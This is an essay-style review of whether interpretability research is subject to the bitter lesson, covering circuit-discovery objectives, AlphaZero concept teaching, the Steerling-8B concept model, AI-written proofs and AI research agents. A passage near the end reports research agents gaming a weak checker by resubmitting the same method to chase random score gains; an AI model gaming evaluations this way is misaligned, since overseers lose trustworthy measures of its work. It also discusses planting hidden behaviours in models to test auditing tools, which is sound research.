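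Concept decoders complicate the comparison because they also use a sparse list. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* defends sparsity on the grounds that people can inspect a short list, whether or not the network stores concepts that way. It suggests logical formulas might eventually work better. On this view, sparsity is a choice about how to present an explanation, and researchers can change it without changing their theory of networks.

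Explanations have no measure of success as clear as winning a game of chess, so interpretability researchers have to optimise substitutes, which can fail when the search is strong. When Conmy and colleagues had their search programs maximise the logit difference between the two names, some small circuits reached more than 15, while the full model reached about 4, so these circuits did the task much better than the model they were supposed to explain. Minimising KL divergence avoids this problem because it favours circuits whose outputs match the model's. But the full model matches itself perfectly, so a person still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller circuit.

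Scaling can help once someone has chosen a suitable objective. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that among models designed to be interpretable, larger ones separate human concepts more cleanly, though this is the company's own research. The older finding that larger image classifiers were no easier to interpret came from models that weren't trained for interpretability.

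The rejoinder therefore refutes only the strong claim that compute makes ideas unnecessary. The weaker claim, that compute outperforms hand analysis once researchers can state a good objective, fits the history of circuit discovery well. Sutton's four cases don't show whether compute could also supply the objective, because the researchers in each case already knew what counted as success.

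## Whether explanations made for humans are exempt from the bitter lesson

Someone could accept Sutton's account of chess, Go, speech and vision and still think that interpretability is different, because its product has to make sense to people. The argument has four steps:

1. The bitter lesson is about tasks with a score that computation can push up, such as the result of a chess game.
2. An explanation of a network succeeds only if a person understands it.
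3. No score captures whether a person understands something.
4. Human concepts therefore belong to the goal of interpretability, and more computation won't make them dispensable, as it did in chess.

An explanation made for humans may have to use human concepts, but that doesn't mean researchers should rely on those concepts to find it. Speech recognition systems, one of Sutton's examples, also had to produce words that people use, and statistical methods still beat those built on human knowledge of speech.

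Researchers could score speech recognition systems by comparing their transcripts with what the speaker had said. The case for exempting human-designed interpretability methods from the bitter lesson therefore depends mostly on whether anyone can score how well people understand a network.

### Scoring understanding

Computation can help with a goal even if the score measures that goal imperfectly. Companies improve chat assistants by training them on people's ratings, for example, though nobody has a formula for a good answer. The score only has to keep tracking what people want, even when a program optimizes heavily for it.

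The obvious candidate is prediction. Someone who understands a network should be able to say what it will do with a new input, so researchers can measure

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people guess the network's output correctly 60% of the time unaided and 80% after reading an explanation, the gain is 20 percentage points. The unaided baseline matters because a lot of behaviour is easy to predict without an explanation. A language model can also make the guesses instead of people, as in the simulation scores for neuron descriptions, which makes the measure practical to optimise.

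Choosing explanations by how much they improve people's predictions of a network can favour false ones. Suppose a bank's network decides on loans by postcode, in a city where postcode and income are closely correlated. People told that the network approves high earners predict its decisions correctly 90% of the time. People given the true explanation, a long list of postcodes, keep losing track of it and are right 80% of the time. A program that searched for the explanation that most improved people's predictions would pick the false one, and a more powerful search would be better at finding explanations like it.

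The false explanation fails for rich applicants in poor postcodes. A test on such applicants would expose it, and computers are good at searching for inputs for which two explanations predict different outputs. So part of the problem is choosing hard enough tests, and compute can help with that too.

Another safeguard is to check the explanation against the network's internal activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. The story about income could pass a weak behavioural test, but it would not be explanatorily faithful if no layer of the network computed income.

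This check doesn't need a human reader, but it can't replace one, because a complete copy of the weights is perfectly faithful and explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about compression. They think of an explanation as a shorter description of the data that helps someone understand it, so a zip file doesn't count, because it is shorter but doesn't help anyone understand the data.

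They also argue that the best explanation depends on who is reading it and why. A reader's existing concepts affect what they find easy to follow, and someone who has to guarantee the behaviour of a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly. If so, no single number can measure understanding for everybody, and people have to decide how precise an explanation should be before a computer can search for it.

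No score fully captures understanding, but the argument for exemption works only if every available score is so poor that optimising it doesn't help. Optimising for prediction on difficult inputs, combined with checks on the network's internals, seems likely to help, though nobody has shown how reliable this measure remains under a very strong search.

### When the reader is another model

People also may not need to understand the explanation themselves. A model could read one that is far too long for a person, such as an account of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs at each token. Researchers could then score explanations automatically by how well they help the reader model predict the explained model's behavior or find its faults, and the bitter lesson would fully apply.

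But the goal would have changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to a prophecy from an oracle, which people can believe only for reasons outside the prophecy itself, such as the oracle's track record. Someone who receives only an AI auditor's verdict is in the same position.

A detector with a good record is enough for some purposes, such as blocking harmful requests, even if nobody knows how it works. A record is much less useful for rare failures, because there are few past cases to learn from, and for failures that the auditor shares with the model it audits.

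An arrangement between the two seems more likely, in which a model reads the long explanation and answers people's questions about it in terms they can follow and check. People would need to understand the answers but not the full explanation. Humans would therefore still need to understand explanations, but fewer of them, and less of each one, than the exemption argument assumes.

### Explanatory optimism

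The argument also assumes that there are explanations people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the principle of explanatory optimism. It holds, roughly, that people could understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, meaning networks that have learned more than a list of memorised answers.

They describe it using two sets of concepts, those the machine uses and those people understand. Where the sets overlap, people can follow the machine immediately. People could learn some of the machine's other concepts with effort and a good explanation. Others may be "alien concepts", which affect the machine's behaviour but which no explanation could convey to a person. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the machine's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

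Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that either form is true. They present the principle as a conjecture on which the field depends, and ask other researchers to state it precisely and then prove or refute it. If the weak form were false, human understanding would still be the goal of interpretability research, but neither ideas nor compute could achieve it.

The strong form allows people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools. It is modeled on the computer science result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for a similar result about which minds can explain which others.

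The comparison with computers isn't very reassuring, because simulating something is different from understanding it. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second would finish in about 500 years, and would then know the token but not why the model produced it.

The word "most" in the weak form is hard to define too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring the share of variance explained, but the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in a model's activations and still has a large effect on its reasoning. The part an explanation leaves out may also be where the risks are, as Hendrycks and Hiscott warned about short explanations.

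### What probes find in chess networks

Chess is a good test case because people have written down their concepts over centuries and programs now play far better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from the trained network's activations.

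This supports explanatory optimism, since two very different learners seem to have developed some of the same concepts. But like other readouts, it doesn't show that the network uses the information.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe the network as drifting towards "alien representations", even though the deeper layers are responsible for its better play.

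A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers only have to choose a move, so the network may discard information about the centre once it has used it. Even if the deeper layers do contain unfamiliar concepts, somebody has to try teaching them to people to find out whether people could learn them, because a test for familiar concepts can't show this.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

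In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach concepts found in AlphaZero to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The team first had to find concepts without knowing what to look for. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. They took one continuation it preferred and several it rated lower, then searched for a direction in the network's activations that was more active at every step of the preferred continuation than in the others. They wanted directions with few nonzero entries, much as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours few active features. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

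This gave them many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained this student on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
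- **Is it new to people?** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from those on human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

At those rates, fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive.

Each grandmaster then worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

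| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In a puzzle for one of AlphaZero's concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

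The results are promising but thin. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, is statistically significant. A simple count is less convincing, because if improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the ten concepts where performance changed would happen about 11% of the time.

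The players may also have learned a more general habit of looking for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level already look for them routinely. Random positions provided a comparison for the student networks, but no grandmaster studied random positions, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The filtering also limits what the study shows about explanatory optimism. The people saw only concepts that another network could learn from a small set of examples, so their success doesn't show that people can learn most of AlphaZero's concepts. Nobody tried to teach a person the other 97.6%, so failing the filter doesn't show that those concepts are alien.

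The study partly weakens the exemption argument, which treats human concepts as a fixed standard that explanations have to meet. Some of the players apparently learned new concepts, and if a reader's concepts can change, an explanation doesn't have to be limited to what people already know.

Schut and colleagues also measured human understanding by having grandmasters predict AlphaZero's moves. It is less clear what the grandmasters understood, because they saw only examples of each concept, without a description, and Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. Being able to apply an idea is useful to a player, but someone who wants to check a model for deception probably needs an explanation they can state and question.

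### Training a model to use human concepts

Researchers can make a network use human concepts instead of teaching people the network's own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

The team built its list of human concepts mostly automatically. A language model attached descriptive tags to 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. A clustering program grouped similar tags, and the language model named the groups. The team removed incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. They then trained another model to apply these labels to the rest of the training text.

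Steerling has a concept module between its transformer and its output. The module splits the final vector into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is a sum of directions for labelled concepts, u is a sum of directions for unlabelled concepts that the model finds itself, and e is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, each token's logit is also a sum of three parts. Anyone can therefore see exactly how much a labelled concept added to a token's logit, and can strengthen or weaken that concept directly.

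Madsen and colleagues trained models of this kind over a thousandfold range of compute, and all four measures of interpretability they tracked improved as compute grew. The table gives the forecast for Steerling-8B, based on the smaller models, and the value the team then measured.

| Measure | What it tests | Better when | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Does the model detect the right labelled concepts? | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
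| Independence loss | Do labelled and unlabelled parts carry different information? | Lower | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | How much of the logit comes from k and u? | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Do a concept's directions promote words that fit its label? | Higher, up to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Making Steerling interpretable seems to have reduced its ability only modestly. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is good evidence against the common view that a model has to become much weaker to be more interpretable.

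It's weaker evidence that people understand larger models better, because none of the four measures involves people. Two of them, concept loss and independence loss, are also part of the model's training loss, so we should expect them to improve with more training.

The contribution score counts unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. Suppose the labelled part contributes 1 to a token's logit, the unlabelled part 6 and the remainder 1. The score is then 0.875, almost the same as Steerling's, although a person could name the source of only an eighth of the total. Training also pushes the unlabelled part to absorb whatever the labelled part misses, so a high score doesn't show that the model relies mainly on labelled concepts.

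Concept alignment comes closest to measuring whether the concepts make sense, and the team didn't train the model for it directly. But the judge is another language model, and Madsen and colleagues warn that such a judge can approve a fluent label for something no person would recognise. The fitted curve for Steerling's type of model also levels off at 3.92 out of 5, though the uncertainty range extends to 5, so it's unclear how much further scaling would help.

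A label can be accurate but incomplete. In an example from the paper, a direction labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. The calculated effect of that direction on the output would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand what information the model was using.

The team tested the labels on people. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of passages with a given concept, and had to name the concept themselves. This is harder than approving a suggested name, which annotators might accept just because it sounds plausible. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second, blind test on 34 concepts, annotators rated computer-generated labels about as highly as labels written by other people.

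This suggests that many of the labels are meaningful, but it doesn't show whether understanding improves with scale. The annotators judged lists of words from the training text, not the model's behaviour, and models of every size used the same concept list. In a better test, people would predict what small and large models do, with and without the concept explanations.

Most of the model also remains unexplained. The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the transformer beneath it still determines which concepts apply. Madsen and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the explanation is faithful to the last step of the computation but leaves out the earlier ones.

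### The goal and the methods

The goal of human understanding is exempt from the bitter lesson, at least when people need to understand a model themselves and not just receive a verdict about it. An explanation that no person can follow doesn't meet that need, however well it scores. But human understanding is a less rigid standard than the argument for an exemption implies, because people can learn new concepts and leave some of the reading to other models.

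Methods for explaining networks to humans don't seem to be exempt from the bitter lesson. The AlphaZero study used optimisation to find candidate concepts, rather than starting from a list of chess principles. It then used a trained network to select among them, and brought in people at the end to test whether the results were useful. Madsen and colleagues did write human concepts into their model's objective, but they used language models to collect and apply the labels at a scale no human team could have managed.

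Ayonrinde and Jaburi would point out that no method is free of human theory, and the search for AlphaZero's concepts assumed, as SAEs do, that a concept is a sparse direction. But that assumption can still be replaced when a different one produces explanations that are more useful to people.

Steerling's fixed list is probably the part most exposed to the bitter lesson. A list of concepts drawn from existing text can't include concepts that a model discovers, such as the new chess ideas. Those would have to go into the unlabelled part. As a model learns more that people don't know, the list will cover a smaller share of its concepts. Guide Labs could extend the list, but somebody would first have to work out what the unlabelled concepts are and teach them to people.

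That makes readers' time a scarce input, alongside ideas and compute. A computer can produce millions of candidate explanations, but the grandmasters had time for only 13 concepts. Language models can take over much of the testing, but only if their judgments agree with people's. Researchers could check this by increasingly optimising explanations for a model reader and regularly testing how well those explanations help people make predictions on unfamiliar inputs. If people's predictions kept improving, the search for good explanations could rely mostly on compute. If they stopped improving or got worse while the model's score kept rising, the search would still need human judgment.

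## Whether AI research agents can supply the ideas

In the episodes so far, people had the main ideas and used compute to carry them out. If AI research agents can come up with useful new concepts, anyone who can pay for computing time can buy ideas as well as experiments, and it matters much less whether ideas or compute is scarce.

In the economists' formula, agents that turn compute into ideas could greatly increase progress, even if ideas and compute are strong complements (r = −1). With one unit of ideas and 100 units of compute, progress is 1.98, and more compute alone can never raise it above 2. Suppose half of the compute goes to agents that produce one unit of ideas for every 10 units of compute they use. Ideas rise from 1 to 6 and only 50 units of compute remain for experiments, but progress rises to 10.7. With 1,000 units of compute, split the same way, progress is about 93.

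That exchange rate is made up, and nobody has measured the real one for interpretability. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, especially mathematics.

### New concepts in mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle whose variables each take one of k values. Each rule connects two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. In practice, NP-hard means that every known method is hopelessly slow. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard.

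In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code in this sense replaces a value with a much longer string of bits, so that someone can test whether the string is valid by reading only a few of them. The well-known "long code" replaces a value i between 1 and k with a table that gives the i-th bit of every k-bit string. A noise test looks up two strings that are identical except for occasional random bit flips. If each bit flips with probability 5%, a valid table gives the same answer for both strings 95% of the time. A table that gives the majority of a large number of bits does so only about 86% of the time. Moshkovitz says that the AI's code comes from a strange recursive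 construction and differs from both the long code and the short code, another known code.

This is good evidence that an AI system can produce a concept as well as apply one, because the problem asked for a proof without mentioning codes. People still had ideas too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the proof rushed out a milestone result of their own.

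Other results suggest this was not a lucky exception. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix but seems much harder to compute. Anthropic proved that an arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix must have size at least about exp(log^(4/3) n), and OpenAI proved a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The different bounds suggest different proofs. General ability and compute seem to explain two same-day solutions to a problem from the 1970s better than one rare insight does, although one company may have hurried because of the other.

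AI systems may also be less attached to what people in a field believe. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object that AI found after mathematicians had struggled to, arguably because an influential 1996 paper said it could not exist. That kind of help could have benefited interpretability researchers when many of them thought studying single neurons was a dead end.

People can also build on ideas from AI. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson describes a counterexample that people constructed almost entirely themselves, inspired by an AI's refutation of a different conjecture.

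### Old techniques and old questions

The record for elliptic curves is a less encouraging case. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation in two variables, and its rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31 in August 2026, whereas the previous advance had taken people 18 years. Claude beat the record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. By October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on a mathematics forum.

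But these searches rely on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine wrote in a November headline for its *Transformation* column that the race "shows AI's current limits". More compute and more capable AI got further with a human idea, much as larger dictionaries did in interpretability. The curves are also easy to check once found, so a reliable check does not guarantee a new idea.

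A second limit is in posing new questions. In August, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Brown added that it had failed on some other major problems, but that is now out of date because Anthropic has proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. His remark about conjectures has held up better, since people posed the Unique Games Conjecture, Valiant's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, which AI systems then answered.

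Few interpretability questions are as well defined. Much of the work on superposition went into finding a question that researchers could answer by studying a small network.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results when someone else has chosen the problem. Its eight machine-learning tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and defending models against hostile prompts. The model under test only described experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out, so programming skill had little effect on the results. Human experts worked under the same rules, with 40 hours of computation on one graphics card.

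The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that needs 10 hours to reach a result that takes the expert 20 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled about every 15 months.

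These impressive results show that agents get more out of the same compute, not that they supply ideas. In the example above, with one unit of ideas and 100 of compute, multiplying the compute by 2.3 raises progress only from 1.98 to 1.99.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas directly by having an AI judge with web access classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. The judge found none with a component that was new to the literature. It also found none among the human submissions, of which 72% combined published components, 20% followed known recipes and 8% changed a published component. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can invent things, because its tasks apparently did not lead anyone to invent anything.

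In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a larger share of the research. They chose ten bad behaviours, including deception and sycophancy, that existing benchmarks can measure. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model out of the behaviour, tried them and shared their results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and the agents continued for up to 48 hours. Their best methods reduced all ten behaviours and also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

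For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted each idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the competition was sometimes weak.

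In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the human guidance did not help.

The agents still depended on human ideas from the published research they had read. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier work. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, an established family of methods. In one test, the agents achieved 29% of the possible improvement with an initial literature review and 21% without it, although this compares only one run of each kind.

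Agents can produce more unusual ideas when asked. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject proposals that were not novel enough. The winning method's novelty score then rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In a later audit that simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. It therefore seems fairly easy to get novel ideas from agents, but it is harder to know which ones are worth pursuing without trying them.

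### Judging ideas before trying them

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research proposals. Models read two AI-written proposals for safety research and choose between them, and their choices are scored against the preferences of experienced researchers rather than experimental results. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Every other model scored close enough to 50% that guessing could explain the result.

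Even the 60% may be partly luck. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would reach about 60% roughly 40–50% of the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and by a similar amount when it rated one proposal at a time. Luck explains that pattern less well, and the pattern suggests that more compute can improve judgment at least a little.

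The human ratings are also an unreliable standard. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with held-out colleagues only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and a filter for strong confidence, and to an estimated 77% in the final benchmark, which kept only pairs with a clear gap in scores. Before the discussion, the researchers had rated 15 proposals in 90 minutes, or six minutes each. A model that disagrees with them may be a poor judge of research, or the proposals may be hard for anyone to judge so quickly.

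One kind of failure was clearly the models' own. They often focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt about a research problem, although the instructions told raters not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

*TasteVal* also has some evidence on how models do without a clear score. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human baseline came from the version with scores. In a separate test, models had to predict the results of experiments, and the best model closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise.

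### What a checker makes possible

These results differ in how soon and how reliably an agent can find out that it was wrong. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof written in its own formal language, can accept or reject a proof without a person reading it. Benchmark results are less conclusive, but agents can still use them to compare 150 methods. An agent that proposes a new way to interpret neural networks has no similar test, and researchers may need years to find out whether the idea was good. They used superposition as a guide for four years before one of the people who produced the early evidence for it rejected the idea.

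A new way of framing a problem can also change how results are scored. An agent that optimised reconstruction error, the usual measure in 2024, would have discarded the J-lens. Somebody would have had to change the measure before a search could find the J-lens.

Automated checking requires human judgment even in mathematics. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that someone has to check that the Lean statement is the theorem people meant. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, but with an idea such as "this network stores more features than it has dimensions", most of the effort goes into deciding what to state, because people disagree about what a feature is.

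Agents can also exploit a weak checker. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might give it a higher score. The researchers could recognise this because they knew what the score was supposed to measure. They also warn that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure has no benchmark.

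However, Lean checked only the Unique Games proof and did not evaluate the new code that the proof used. The AI system presumably arrived at the code because it helped reach a goal that the system could verify. Interpretability might work the same way, if researchers can find a final goal that is demanding enough. For example, they could hide unwanted behaviours in models through extra training, then give agents a fixed amount of compute to find them. Agents that invented a better way to read the network should find more of the hidden behaviours, and nobody would have to score the invention itself.

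Researchers already plant hidden behaviours in models to test auditing tools, so much of this could start now. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that develop by accident, and a method that exploits traces of the planting could score well but be useless elsewhere. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims and list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem in the field.

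Another difficulty is that people may struggle to understand what AI produces, as happened with the Unique Games proof. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote at the time that apparently almost none of the proofs released with it had yet been understood by anyone. A proof settles whether a theorem is true even if nobody reads it, but an unread explanation of a network is much less useful, since its purpose is to help people understand. AI can also help make results easier to read. According to Gasarch, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch still expects people to need time to understand the proofs and write enlightening versions of them.

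### What agents have contributed to interpretability

In the 2026 attempts to automate interpretability, agents have mostly worked on questions that people had already framed. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent the components of published circuits and asked what each one did. The agents that describe neurons began with a unit that people had chosen. In both cases the agents came up with explanations of individual components and experiments to test them. This is real research work, but the agents did not propose a new kind of component or a new standard for a good explanation.

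This may partly reflect what people asked for, since an agent told to explain a particular neuron has not been asked whether neurons are worth explaining. The poor results on *TASTE* suggest that asking for bolder proposals would leave people with many ideas and no easy way to choose among them. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers doubted that training on a single hard-to-verify benchmark would transfer very well to others, because if it did, models would probably already be much stronger.

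A more informative test would be to train a capable model only on text from before 2020, give it access to small transformers and a large compute budget, and see whether it finds the residual-stream framework, induction heads or something like superposition. Current models have read about all three, so their ability to explain these ideas doesn't show whether they could have discovered them. The test would be expensive, and a model trained on so little text might be too weak for a fair test. Success would still be strong evidence that a capable model with enough compute could have found these ideas.

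### How far compute can replace researchers

Published estimates of how easily compute and research labour substitute for each other are too uncertain to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu estimate two elasticities, one of about zero (strict complements) and one of 2.58 (easy substitutes). Forethought's preferred range for r corresponds to elasticities between 0.83 and 1.

*TasteVal* measures this more directly, though on a smaller scale. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost of a run by 53%. The model's compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. On problems with a clear score, computing time is therefore already a cheap replacement for much skilled labour.

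Jaffe and Sherburn also used their results to extend Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could keep improving AI algorithms without outside help. An important quantity in the model is the return to researcher quality, or how strongly research progress responds to better researchers. If AI systems direct every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself when this return is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above the threshold.

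The result changes a lot if people keep even part of the work. If a third of research spending goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. The calculations also concern research that makes AI more capable, where companies have plenty of scores to optimise. In interpretability, people still have to choose the questions, judge the new concepts and understand the answers, so the human share is likely to stay larger for longer.
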